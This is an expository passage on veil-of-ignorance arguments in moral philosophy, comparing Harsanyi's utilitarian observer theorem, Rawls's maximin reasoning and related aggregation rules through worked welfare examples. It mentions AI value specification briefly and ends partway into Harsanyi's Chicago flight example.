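# Which aggregation rule is chosen behind a veil of ignorance, and whether it matters what the choosers know about themselves

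## What is a veil-of-ignorance procedure, and which rules can it choose between?

People behind a veil of ignorance do not know certain facts about themselves, such as their place in the group they are choosing for. In a veil-of-ignorance procedure, people choose a rule for the whole group, themselves included, from behind a veil that is nearly always imagined. The people choosing are called deliberators.

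A deliberator picks an aggregation rule, which ranks outcomes for a group based on how well each member fares. Groups need such a rule because one outcome is rarely best for everyone. For example, a new road might shorten one town's journeys but make another town noisier. Even if we know exactly how much each resident would gain or lose, we still have to decide how to weigh the gains against the losses to determine whether to build it.

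The economist John Harsanyi published a version of the procedure in 1953, the philosopher John Rawls gave the veil its name, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added a version based on insurance in 1981. They hid different facts from their deliberators and reached different rules. Harsanyi's rule adds everyone's good together, Rawls's puts the worst off first, and Dworkin leaves the division to an insurance market. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) pointed out that he had used the idea before Rawls, and warned that it is useful only with a satisfactory decision rule, meaning an account of how a rational person chooses without knowing how things will turn out for her.

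The same need for a rule arises in value specification, the task of deciding which goals or principles an AI system should follow. A system that serves many people, say by dividing a hospital's appointments among patients, will often help some at the expense of others, so its designers build in some weighting of those people even if they never write it down. In *What is the general Welfare*, the economist Manski (2025) describes the same gap in government. The United States Constitution lists promoting the general welfare as a goal without defining it, and economists must specify a function that measures social welfare before they can look for the best policy. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has proposed a veil of ignorance as one way to choose principles for AI.

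### Why ignorance should make the choice impartial

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, explains the purpose of the veil with an example about taxes. A man who knew that he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare measures count as unjust. If he knew that he was poor, he would most likely propose the opposite. Without this knowledge, he cannot tell which proposal would help him. He still wants to do well for himself, but he can only pursue that by looking for a rule he could accept whether he is wealthy or poor.

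The deliberators therefore do not have to be kind, and Rawls assumes that they take no interest in one another's interests. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, go further and treat a chooser behind the veil as thoroughly partial to the person it represents, and impartiality as a property of the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the idea of an impartial standpoint to David Hume's "judicious spectator", who sets his own concerns aside in imagination and judges actions by their effects on everyone. The veil replaces this effort of imagination with a restriction on information.

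Ignorance also takes away bargaining power. Rawls discusses a case in which the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him twenty-six evenings to Luke's seventeen. Rawls objects that this kind of threat advantage is no basis for a fair division. Behind a veil, neither man would know whether he was the trumpeter, so neither could hold out for better terms. The deliberators would all have the same information and find the same arguments convincing, so Rawls thinks that one of them, selected at random, can stand in for the rest, and he can require a unanimous choice without expecting deadlock.

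This leaves open how much to hide. Hiding each person's place in society is enough to stop the wealthy man from tailoring the tax rule to himself. Rawls hides much more, including what people want from life and what their society is like. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the institutions being judged partly shape people's desires. A chooser who considers every existing desire equally will include racial prejudices that a segregated society has cultivated. Utilitarian critics reply that nobody can tell which principles benefit people without knowing what people want. Rawls accepted that different descriptions of the starting situation lead to different principles, so the choice of which facts to hide needs its own defence.

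### What each deliberator knows

Harsanyi imagines a single observer who has a 1/*n* chance of becoming each of the *n* members of a society. Rawls imagines "parties" who meet in the "original position". Dworkin's version is easiest to compare with the others in Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's formal model, where a "soul" represents each real person behind the veil and buys insurance against bad luck in who that person turns out to be.

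In these models, "ability" means only how much welfare a person gets from a given amount of wealth. Someone whose illness makes an ordinary life expensive has low ability, no matter how much she earns.

| Deliberator | Chance of being each member | Tastes | Attitude to risk | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's observer | Knows that it is equal | Knows everyone's, but not which will be its own | Knows everyone's, but not which will be its own | Knows everyone's, but not which will be its own (an addition by Moreno-Ternero and Roemer) |
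| Rawls's parties | Have no basis for an estimate | Know neither their own nor how common each taste is | Do not know their own | Do not know their own |
| Dworkin's souls in the formal model | Know that each ability is equally likely to be theirs | Know their own, which in the model concern wealth only | Know their own | Know which abilities exist, but not which will be theirs |

Harsanyi's observer knew each person's preferences but had no way to compare one person's welfare with another's. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer added these comparisons, noted in the first row, so that the observer could reach a decision.

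Rawls's parties have general knowledge of economics, psychology and how societies work. Rawls also lets them assume that they will want more rather than less of the primary goods, which are things that help with almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. This assumption lets them rank the options despite how little else they know.

Writers often call Rawls's veil thick and Harsanyi's thin, but they do not always mean the same thing by these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses them to describe whether the chooser knows people's desires and circumstances. Other philosophers use them to describe whether the chooser knows the probabilities. A veil could hide one of these and reveal the other.

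### The candidate rules

Suppose two people, Bob and Andrea, can end up in one of three situations. The numbers stand for welfare, or how well each person's life goes, on a scale that for now lets us compare Bob's welfare with Andrea's.

| Outcome | Bob | Andrea | Average | Lowest | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.18 |

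The **utilitarian rule** is to choose the outcome with the highest total or average welfare. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that total and average select the same outcome whenever the number of people is fixed, so the difference matters only for questions such as population policy. Here the rule selects A. Bob does badly in A, but compared with the other outcomes, Andrea gains more than he loses.

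**Maximin** selects the outcome whose worst-off member fares best, which is B. In moving from C to B, Andrea loses two points and Bob gains one. Maximin would still select B if Andrea had six million points in C, because her losses don't count unless they make her the worst off.

Rawls's **difference principle** is a maximin rule for social and economic inequalities. It measures how people fare in primary goods, whereas the table above uses welfare, and it ranks below other requirements in his theory, including equal basic liberties. There is also a maximin rule for individual choice under uncertainty, by which a person takes the option whose worst possible result is best. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* distinguishes this rule from the difference principle, and a person could accept either one without the other.

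A **prioritarian rule** gives extra but not absolute weight to gains for the worse off. It usually does this by transforming each person's welfare with a function that rises more and more slowly, then adding up the results. With the square root, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one unit to the total, and so does raising someone from 4 to 9, so a three-point gain for the worse-off person counts as much as a five-point gain for the better-off one. Under this rule, C scores highest at 4.18, while A and B tie at 4.

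The square root is one of many possible choices. If each person's welfare *w* contributes −1/*w* instead, which favours the worse off more strongly, B and C tie at −1/2. With a still stronger priority, B wins. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer, who credit the philosopher Derek Parfit with the term prioritarianism, place these rules between two extremes, utilitarianism and maximin.

A **floor-constrained average** rule picks the outcome with the highest average among those that guarantee everyone a set minimum. A floor of 3 rules out A, because Bob gets only 1 point there, and the rule then picks C, which has a higher average than B. The result depends heavily on the floor. A floor of 1 lets A back in, and a floor of 4 leaves only B. Above 4, no outcome qualifies and the rule gives no answer.

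Harsanyi explains that the utilitarian rule depends on comparing differences in welfare across people, while maximin depends on comparing levels. In the example, if we add 6 to Bob's number in every outcome, as if someone had misjudged where his zero lies, A still has the highest sum. But the lowest numbers become 7 in A, 4 in B and 6 in C, so maximin switches from B to A. If we instead triple Bob's original numbers, as if someone had misjudged the size of his units, the sums become 12, 16 and 15, and the utilitarian rule switches from A to B.

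### Equal wealth and equal welfare

B is the only outcome that equalises welfare. Whether it also equalises wealth depends on what Bob and Andrea each need. In an example from Moreno-Ternero and Roemer, Bob needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to reach any given level of welfare. Suppose they share 12 units of wealth, and each unit gives Andrea one point of welfare and Bob half a point. An equal split of 6 and 6 leaves Bob with 3 points and Andrea with 6, which is outcome C. To reach outcome B, Bob must get 8 units and Andrea 4.

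So "egalitarian" means little unless we specify what the rule equalises, because the split that equalises wealth is different from the one that equalises welfare. Manski gives a medical example. If a treatment works better for some groups of patients than for others, treating every group at the same rate produces unequal health, so equal health requires treating groups at different rates.

### Gambles, utility and risk aversion

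Choosing a rule behind a veil resembles choosing a gamble, which is how a theory of gambling came into the argument. If a deliberator has an even chance of being Bob or Andrea, outcome A gives them an even chance of 1 or 9.

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a number scale that represents one person's preferences among gambles. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0 for Alan and $100 has a utility of 1. A coin toss that pays him $100 or nothing then has a utility of one half. If he finds a sure $25 exactly as good as the toss, $25 also has a utility of one half. Harsanyi stresses that differences on such a scale have a meaning in behaviour. Saying that the first $25 and the next $75 add the same amount of utility for Alan means that he is indifferent between the toss and the sure $25.

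Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. Suppose Alan can choose between a sure $50 and a coin toss that pays $36 or $64. Both average $50, so if he is risk-averse he takes the sure sum. If his utility for *x* dollars is √*x*/10, which fits his earlier answer, the toss has a utility of (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. A sure $49 has the same utility, so he would pay up to a dollar to avoid the risk.

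Economists often express the degree of risk aversion as a single number, ρ, in the formula *v*(*x*) = *x*^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or *v*(*x*) = log *x* when ρ = 1. At ρ = 0 the person is indifferent to risk and considers only the average. Alan's square root corresponds to ρ = 1/2, and higher values mean more risk aversion.

Alan's square root has the same arithmetic as the prioritarian one but a different meaning. His applies to his own money and describes how he feels about risk, while the prioritarian one applies to different people's welfare and expresses a judgement about whose gains matter more. Scholars dispute whether we can learn anything about that judgement from attitudes to risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow and Rawls both objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance, but Harsanyi disagreed.

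Another difficulty is that the zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Alan's utilities by ten does not change which gambles he will accept, but it makes his gains count for ten times as much when someone adds his utilities to Barbara's. Knowing every gamble that Alan and Barbara would accept is therefore not enough to tell whether it is better to be Alan with $1,000 or Barbara with $3,000. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer put that question to Harsanyi's observer, who must answer it to choose a division of wealth.

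## Why does Harsanyi's impartial observer add up utilities?

Harsanyi's observer adds up utilities because it treats a society as a gamble in which the prizes are being each of its members, and the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes. An observer with an equal chance of becoming Andrea or Bob therefore values a society at the average of the utility of being Andrea and the utility of being Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the additive form of the rule to this averaging, which reflects the laws of probability. It is harder to say what the utilities measure, and why one person's should be on the same scale as another's.

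Harsanyi's 1953 version of the argument takes two pages and has no symbols, as Mongin (2001) points out in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. Harsanyi stated it formally only in a 1977 book. The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar argument in 1945. Vickrey's chooser picks an economy to join, with an equal chance of receiving each income in it, and judges all the incomes by his own tastes. Mongin objects that different choosers will then agree on a rule only if they all have the same attitude to risk, and that a person who judges other people's lives by his own tastes has not really set aside his own point of view. In a 1955 footnote, Harsanyi changed the thought experiment so that the observer takes on each person's attitudes and tastes as well as their circumstances.

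### The derivation, with $100 to divide

Suppose we have $100 to divide between Andrea and Bob. Both have the same attitude toward gambles as Alan in the previous section, so we can write each one's utility for *W* dollars as *v*(*W*) = √*W*/10.

Harsanyi starts by giving the observer an equal chance of being each person. One division of the money is morally better than another if the observer would prefer it under those odds. For the observer, giving Andrea $80 and Bob $20 is therefore an even gamble between being Andrea with $80 and being Bob with $20.

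To rank such gambles, the observer needs preferences over positions of the form "being person *i* with wealth *W*". Economists call these extended preferences, and they can require very difficult comparisons. In an example that Mongin takes from the economist Amartya Sen, the observer has to decide whether it is worse to be a devout Hindu who eats beef or a devout Muslim who eats pork, judging each act from within that person's faith. Harsanyi assumes that the observer can compare any two positions in this way, and that its preferences among gambles over positions satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A single numerical scale then represents all these preferences.

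Suppose the observer considers being Bob with nothing the worst position, with a utility of 0, and being Andrea with $100 the best, with a utility of 1. Being Andrea with nothing has a utility of 0.2, which means the observer is indifferent between that position and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best position and an 80% chance of the worst. Being Bob with $100 has a utility of 0.4.

The remaining premise is the principle of acceptance, which requires the observer to adopt a person's preferences among gambles when it imagines being that person. Andrea finds a sure $25 as good as a coin toss for $100 or nothing, so the observer must find being Andrea with $25 as good as a coin toss between being Andrea with $100 and being Andrea with nothing. Being Andrea with $25 therefore has a utility of 0.6, halfway between 1 and 0.2. By the same reasoning, being Andrea with *W* dollars has a utility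 of 0.2 + 0.8*v*(*W*) on the observer's scale, and being Bob with *W* dollars has a utility of 0.4*v*(*W*).

In general, the observer's utility for being person *i* with wealth *W* is *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*W*) + *b*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is a positive number. Acceptance makes the observer share each person's preferences among gambles. Those preferences determine a utility scale except for its zero and unit, so the observer's scale for being person *i* must be *v*ᵢ, the person's own scale, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

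The last step is to take the average. If Andrea gets *W*₁ and Bob gets *W*₂, the observer's utility is half of 0.2 + 0.8*v*(*W*₁) plus half of 0.4*v*(*W*₂). The 0.2 is the same for every division, and halving everything does not change how the divisions rank, so the observer maximises 0.8*v*(*W*₁) + 0.4*v*(*W*₂). With more people, it maximises the sum of *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ) over everyone.

In the example, this sum is highest when Andrea gets $80 and Bob gets $20. Bob gets the smaller share even though the observer judges him worse off than Andrea at every level of wealth. This is because the split that maximizes the sum depends only on how much each extra dollar adds to each person's utility.

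### Where the weights come from

The weights of 0.8 and 0.4 come from where the observer happened to place each person's best and worst positions, not from any premise in the derivation. Andrea's weight is the distance on the observer's scale between being Andrea with nothing and being Andrea with $100, and Bob's is the corresponding distance for Bob.

A different observer might value being Bob with $100 at 1 and being Andrea with $100 at 0.7, while keeping the earlier values for being either of them with no money. This observer's weights are 0.5 for Andrea and 1 for Bob, so it gives Andrea $20 and Bob $80. It has the same equal chances, obeys the same axioms and accepts the same preferences among gambles. An observer with equal weights would give each of them $50. With suitable weights, any division that leaves both of them some money can come out best.

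The observer can give Andrea's and Bob's utilities unequal weights without favouring either person, since it still has a one-half chance of being each. The weights convert their private scales into the observer's, much as a fixed factor converts inches into centimetres. If we measured Andrea's utility in units that already include the 0.8, we could write the rule as a plain sum. Mongin points out that this settles nothing, because other units would serve just as well and bring in other weights. We have no reason yet to prefer one conversion to another.

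Harsanyi held that comparisons of satisfaction between people are factual, and that basic psychological laws determine how satisfied anyone is, given their circumstances and character. An observer who knew all these laws could work out how satisfied a person with Bob's upbringing and constitution would be with $100. Every other observer who knew them would get the same answer, because the laws are the same whoever applies them. Harsanyi admitted that nobody has this knowledge, but thought that observers disagree only because they lack it.

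Mongin grants the psychological laws for the sake of argument but still rejects the conclusion, because predicting how satisfied someone will be differs from preferring to be that person. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich, worried banker would rather be a poor, lighthearted shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Both may understand the two lives perfectly, and even agree on how fully each satisfies the person living it, but still rank them in opposite ways. If so, each observer has their own extended preferences and their own weighted sum, a result Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem.

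An ethical premise can also justify equal weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Harsanyi stated his own version of this principle in 1977. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk apply it to another of his theorems, which also ends in a sum of utilities, but the same step works here. Suppose Andrea is at welfare level 5 and Bob at level 3. Swapping their levels must leave the sum unchanged, so Andrea's utility at 5 plus Bob's at 3 equals Andrea's at 3 plus Bob's at 5. Rising from 3 to 5 therefore adds as much utility for Bob as for Andrea. The same holds for every other pair of levels, so the two utility scales can differ only by a constant, which makes no difference to any comparison.

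This is a sound way to equalise the weights, but it requires us to know already when Andrea and Bob are equally well off, and we cannot learn that from preferences among gambles. The principle is also itself a moral claim, which weakens Harsanyi's suggestion that his conclusion rests mostly on a theory of rational choice.

### Ignorance or equal treatment

The equal chance can describe the observer's ignorance or express the moral demand that everyone should count equally. On the first reading, the observer treats every identity as equally likely because it has no idea who it will be, following a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace. Mongin thinks that the theorem's supporters confuse the two readings.

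If the equal chance describes ignorance, it needs a defence that Harsanyi hardly gave. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think that rationality requires a person to have some probabilities but does not dictate which. An ignorant observer might then believe that it is twice as likely to be Andrea as Bob. Mongin works out a version of the theorem for such observers. He compares how an observer ranks gambles with stated odds of being each person with how it ranks societies when no odds are stated. Together, the two rankings reveal a unique probability for each identity, and this also removes the arbitrariness in the units. However, the weights are then usually unequal and vary between observers. Using the actual frequencies of different tastes and circumstances would not generally make them equal either.

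If the equal chance expresses equal treatment, the weights are equal because equality was assumed at the start. Mongin does not think this is wrong, but says it "begs too much of the conclusion". He prefers the reading based on ignorance because it at least provides an argument, though the argument does not establish utilitarianism. He concludes that no version of the theorem can fully derive the utilitarian rule from impartiality.

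### A sum of utilities and a sum of welfare

Even if the weights are equal, Harsanyi's argument faces a further objection, which Sen raised in 1976 and the economist John Weymark developed in 1991. The utilitarian rule adds up welfare, but Harsanyi's observer adds up numbers that represent preferences among gambles, and nothing in the premises makes these the same quantity. Daskal (2015) notes in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that the philosopher John Broome calls this the "standard objection".

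If the observer's utility for a position is the square root of the welfare in it, then maximising the sum of utilities means maximising the sum of the square roots of welfare, which is the prioritarian rule from the previous section. The observer would choose outcome C from that section's table rather than A, the utilitarian choice. This observer breaks none of Harsanyi's premises. It is just cautious about welfare, and prefers a sure 5 points to a coin toss for 10 or nothing.

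The theorem therefore links a person's attitude to risk in welfare to a rule about inequality in welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this link a significant result in itself. The observer is a utilitarian if the right attitude to such risks is neutrality, and gives priority to the worse off if it is aversion. But Harsanyi's premises do not determine which attitude is right.

The economist John Roemer makes the same objection with an example in *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian* (2008), his chapter in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's collection *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. Alicia cares only about her welfare, and *x* dollars give her √*x* units of it. She is usually low in spirits, but gambles excite her. When she faces a gamble, her welfare is the square root of the average prize. A coin toss for $100 or nothing gives her √50, or about 7.1 units,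 although the welfare from its two prizes averages 5.

Alicia picks whichever gamble gives her more welfare, so she always picks the one with the higher average prize. This makes her indifferent to risk in money, and her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for *x* dollars can be *x*. Bogdan is exactly like her, and both agree that a unit of welfare matters as much in his life as in hers.

Harsanyi's observer must therefore rank divisions of cash by a weighted sum of dollars, while a utilitarian would rank them by the average of √*x*. Suppose the choice is between $50 for each of them and $110 for Bogdan alone. With equal weights, the observer prefers to give Bogdan the $110, because it is more than the $100 they would get in total from the even split. The utilitarian prefers the even split, because average welfare is about 7.1 if they each get $50 and about 5.2 if Bogdan gets $110.

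Roemer argues that giving Alicia a larger weight in this case does not rescue the observer. An observer who may choose the weights after seeing the options has no fixed rule, since on any ordinary range of divisions some weights will favour whichever efficient one we like. Once the weights are fixed, the observer and the utilitarian will disagree for some options. No fixed multiplier can turn dollars into welfare for Alicia and Bogdan, because the relation between dollars and welfare is a curve.

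He makes the point again with a single person. Suppose either Alicia or Bogdan will receive $100, with equal chances, and they can agree beforehand that the winner will pay the loser part of it. Alicia is indifferent to risk in money, so she is happy with no transfer. Her welfare will then be 10 or 0, an average of 5, whereas sharing equally would have guaranteed her about 7.1. She is adding up dollars across the two possibilities, even though it looks as if she is adding up her welfare.

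### Can the utility scale measure welfare?

The best reply on Harsanyi's behalf is that welfare gets its scale from preferences among gambles, or from judgements about which gambles are better for a person. Roemer stipulates that $100 gives Alicia twice as much welfare as $25. A defender of Harsanyi can ask what makes it twice as much. If her choices among gambles show that $100 is worth four times as much to her as $25, perhaps there is nothing more to know about how much welfare each sum gives her.

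This reply has to assume more if welfare has definite quantities of its own. It then needs what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as great. On this hypothesis, a life with 10 units of welfare is no better for someone than a coin toss between 20 units and none. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Impartiality can give the hypothesis some indirect support. If everyone's utility must be the same function of welfare, then the same attitude to risk in welfare must be right for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. But it is hard to believe that one attitude must be right for everyone.

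Welfare may instead have no definite quantities until we choose a way to measure it. In an example Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, we can see which of two boxes in a warehouse is bigger by checking which fits through the door, but "twice as big" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Likewise, we might know that one life is better than another without knowing by how much. Broome proposes using gambles to define the differences, and Greaves thinks this is a plausible way to settle a question that otherwise has no definite answer. The observer's sum is then a sum of welfare because we have defined welfare to make it one.

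This version avoids the doubtful claim about double-or-nothing bets, but it requires a reason to prefer gambles to other ways of measuring welfare. Health economists also measure how good a state of health is by asking how much time in it would be worth a year in good health. That method assumes that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare at each time. Another method counts the smallest changes in pleasure a person can notice, so sensitive people are counted as gaining more from the same improvement in their circumstances. If one of these methods gives the true scale, the observer may be a prioritarian.

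I don't think the objection refutes Harsanyi, because a defender can consistently adopt the gambling scale. But it does show that the utilitarian conclusion depends on a view about what welfare is, which the veil does not supply. Daskal mentions another defence, by the philosopher Mathias Risse, that instead understands welfare in terms of idealised desires. Daskal allows that the standard objection may well succeed against Harsanyi, but does not think it explains the core of Harsanyi's disagreement with Rawls.

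### Life chances and accidents of birth

So far, the observer has treated a chance of being Andrea like any other chance. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, drop this assumption. They separate "accidents of birth", the imaginary lottery over who the observer will be, from "life chances", the real risks people face.

Suppose Andrea and Bob both need a kidney machine and the hospital has only one. For either of them, getting the machine has a utility of 1 and going without has a utility of 0. If the hospital gives the machine to Andrea, the observer has a one-half chance of being Andrea and getting it. If the hospital tosses a coin, the observer also has a one-half chance of getting it, whether they turn out to be Andrea or Bob. Harsanyi's observer therefore assigns both policies an expected utility of one half and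 is indifferent between them.

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair-minded person might prefer the coin, because it gives both patients a chance. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being each person, so another lottery would add nothing. This answer works only if an imaginary chance of having been Andrea is as good as a real chance of getting the machine, and Bob, who never had a real chance, might well deny that it is.

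Grant and colleagues keep most of Harsanyi's premises, including the principle of acceptance and the axiom of independence. Under independence, adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others does not change which of them is better. But they require each agent to satisfy independence only for the lotteries that agent faces, which are life chances for Andrea and Bob and accidents of birth for the observer. They also assume that people disagree enough that any option better for one person is worse for someone else.

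The observer then maximises the sum of *z*ᵢφᵢ(*U*ᵢ) over everyone, where *z*ᵢ is the chance of being person *i* and *U*ᵢ is that person's expected utility from the risks they face. The function φᵢ, which is new here, converts each person's expected utility into the observer's. It must increase with expected utility but need not be linear. Grant and colleagues call this family of rules generalized utilitarianism.

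If we use the square root for everyone's φ, the observer is no longer indifferent about the kidney machine. Giving it to Andrea outright is worth half of √1 plus half of √0, which is 0.5. The coin gives each patient an expected utility of one half, so it is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. A lottery that gave Andrea an 80% chance and Bob 20% would be worth about 0.67. An observer whose φ flattens out like this cares about how evenly people's prospects are spread, as well as about the average.

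The premises allow this concern for fairness without requiring it. Grant and colleagues imagine a society whose members dread risk, and an observer who hardly minds it. This observer might prefer a society in which people already know their fates when they are born, because that spares them uncertainty. Its φ curves the other way, and it would rather have fates settled by accidents of birth than by life chances.

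The functions can also differ from person to person, which lets the observer take account of who bears a risk. Suppose the good is divisible and the observer thinks any given share of it is equally good for Andrea and Bob. Andrea finds an even chance of getting the whole good as good as getting half for sure, but Bob would accept a third for sure instead of the gamble. The observer must then prefer to face the gamble as Andrea rather than as Bob. Harsanyi's plain sum rules out this combination of judgements, because if Andrea's and Bob's utilities are equal for every sure share, they must also be equal for gambles over those shares.

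The axiom that restores the plain sum is indifference between life chances and accidents of birth. Suppose the observer finds it equally good to be Andrea when Bob has the machine and to be Bob when Andrea has it. In both cases, the observer lacks the machine. We could give the observer some chance of getting it in two ways. We could keep the observer as Andrea and let a real lottery decide who gets the machine, or keep the machine with Andrea and let the imaginary lottery decide who the observer is. If the chances are the same, the axiom requires the observer to be indifferent between the two methods, whatever those chances are. Each φᵢ must then be a straight line, so its slope and constant can be absorbed into the person's utility scale, leaving the weighted sum that Harsanyi derived.

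Harsanyi never stated this as a separate axiom. It enters his proof because he applies independence to every mixture, including those that combine the two kinds of lottery. Someone who accepts independence as a mark of rational choice may therefore accept his conclusion without noticing that they have also dismissed Diamond's concern. Grant and colleagues show that the sum also follows if the observer satisfies independence separately for each kind of lottery, provided there are at least three people and preferences are sufficiently varied. But the observer must then satisfy independence directly for risks that other people would face, which they consider a strong assumption.

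Either way, the axiom restores the form of the sum, but it doesn't fix the weights or show that the sum adds up welfare. According to Grant and colleagues, even if everyone knew and could compare how well off each person was in every situation, two impartial observers could choose different policies, because one might be more cautious than the other about who they would turn out to be. To make them agree on a utilitarian rule, we would have to assume that each observer's utility for being a person equals both that person's own utility and that person's welfare.

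## Why did Rawls expect maximin, and does his veil deliver it?

Rawls expected maximin because he put his parties in a position where he thought a sensible person would guard against the worst outcome first. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they are not given an equal chance of being anyone, so they cannot average over those chances, and they are choosing the terms of their whole lives.

### What Rawls hides, and why

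The parties know neither their class nor their natural talents. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, traces both restrictions to the idea that people are not responsible for the family or abilities they are born with, since nobody chooses them. Rawls therefore regards the resulting advantages as morally arbitrary and keeps them from influencing the parties' choice.

Rawls also hides each party's conception of the good, meaning her view of what makes a life worth living. Someone who knew she belonged to the majority religion might accept a rule that let the majority restrict other faiths. The parties pursue primary goods instead. Rawls admits that some people may not want more of these, perhaps for religious reasons, but says nobody has to accept a larger share. The argument requires primary goods to be neutral between ways of life. Kis doubts that they are, since extra income does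 more for a collector of paintings than for a hermit.

If the parties knew their attitudes to risk, cautious people would favour cautious rules and the choice would reflect their temperaments. Rawls therefore rules out any special attitude to risk. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls later denied that his argument assumes risk aversion, and agreed that it would be very weak if it did.

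Gustafsson says that Rawls withholds probabilities from the parties because they should not try to estimate the facts the veil is meant to hide.

### From equal shares to the difference principle

One of Rawls's arguments does not depend on a theory of choice under uncertainty. A party cannot reasonably expect more than an equal share of primary goods and has no reason to accept less, so the parties start from equality. Suppose equal shares give each of three groups 10 units, and higher pay for difficult jobs would raise output enough to give them 12, 15 and 30. Everyone gains, and Rawls assumes the parties do not envy one another, so they allow the inequality.

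But a scheme that gives the groups 11, 30 and 60 also improves on equality for everyone. Rawls prefers the first scheme because, starting from equality, "those who benefit least have, so to speak, a veto". It is not obvious why only they should have one. Someone with 60 units could equally object to losing half so that another person can have 12 instead of 11. Rawls needs a further reason for the parties to favor the worst-off group.

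This is where the maximin rule for individual choice comes in. Rawls does not think that people should generally judge options by their worst results. He thinks it is sensible under three conditions:

- The chooser has good reason to give little weight to estimates of probability.
- She cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure for her.
- The other options could turn out in ways that she could hardly accept.

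Rawls argues that the original position meets all three conditions. The veil leaves the parties no basis for assigning probabilities. His principles guarantee basic liberties and a satisfactory minimum, so a party has little reason to gamble for more. The utilitarian rule might permit serious losses of liberty for some people if others gained enough.

### Can the parties live with the result?

Rawls adds that the parties must be able to keep their agreement. Their choice is permanent and they assume that everyone will comply, so they must not accept terms that they could honour only with great difficulty. He calls this the "strains of commitment". A party who accepts the utilitarian rule and turns out to be badly off may have to accept poor prospects for life because other people gain more than she loses. The economist Ken Binmore drops the assumption that anything binds people to such an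 agreement.

The difference principle also imposes strains, since the better off must give up possible gains. Rawls replies that they already benefit from social cooperation, and from advantages that nobody had a prior claim to. This helps explain why they should accept some limit on their gains. To explain why they should give up 30 units so that someone else can gain one, he needs a stronger claim about how much harder it is for the worst off to accept sacrifices.

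Rawls also thinks that lowering the prospects of the worst off for the sake of a larger total treats them merely as means. Harsanyi finds this argument strained. If a resource goes to Andrea instead of Bob because she needs it more, nobody has used Bob's body, abilities or property. And if refusing Bob counts as using him, then satisfying a trivial need of Bob's instead of Andrea's urgent one must count as using her.

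Rawls makes a related argument about stability. A conception of justice is stable if living under it leads people to support it. Rawls thinks the difference principle is more stable than utilitarianism because everyone can see that they benefit from it, whereas a utilitarian society needs its worst-off members to identify strongly with other people's interests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* reports that he later found an inconsistency in his original account of stability and recast it in *Political Liberalism*. He had originally expected citizens to share more of their moral outlook than people in a free society are likely to.

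### How much of this survives in Rawls's later work

Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, find that Rawls modeled the choice in several ways. He began with people who reason strategically about one another, moved to maximin behind the veil, and ended by using the original position as a guide to what is reasonable. Gaus and Thrasher suggest that the early model may be the most promising, because as the chooser becomes more abstract, it gets harder for actual people to see why its choice would be rational for them.

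In a preface dated 1990, Rawls said he would now split the argument into two comparisons. The first compares his principles as a whole with average utility as the only principle of justice. In the second, both sides include equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and they differ only in whether the difference principle or average utility governs what remains. Rawls thought the case for the difference principle "less evident" than the case for the other two principles, and unlikely ever to be as strong.

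The three conditions suggest why. When average utility is the only principle, a party risks losing her basic liberties. When both principles being compared secure those liberties, the worst that can happen is a low income in a free society. That may be bad, but it is much less clearly unacceptable, and a guaranteed minimum income would make it easier to accept. The veil therefore gives Rawls a good argument for protecting people against disaster, but not a full argument for the difference principle. In his later restatement, he does not require the parties to use the maximin rule, and his case for the difference principle relies more on reciprocity and stability.

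### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

In his 1975 critique, Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job nearby. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there and the plane might crash.

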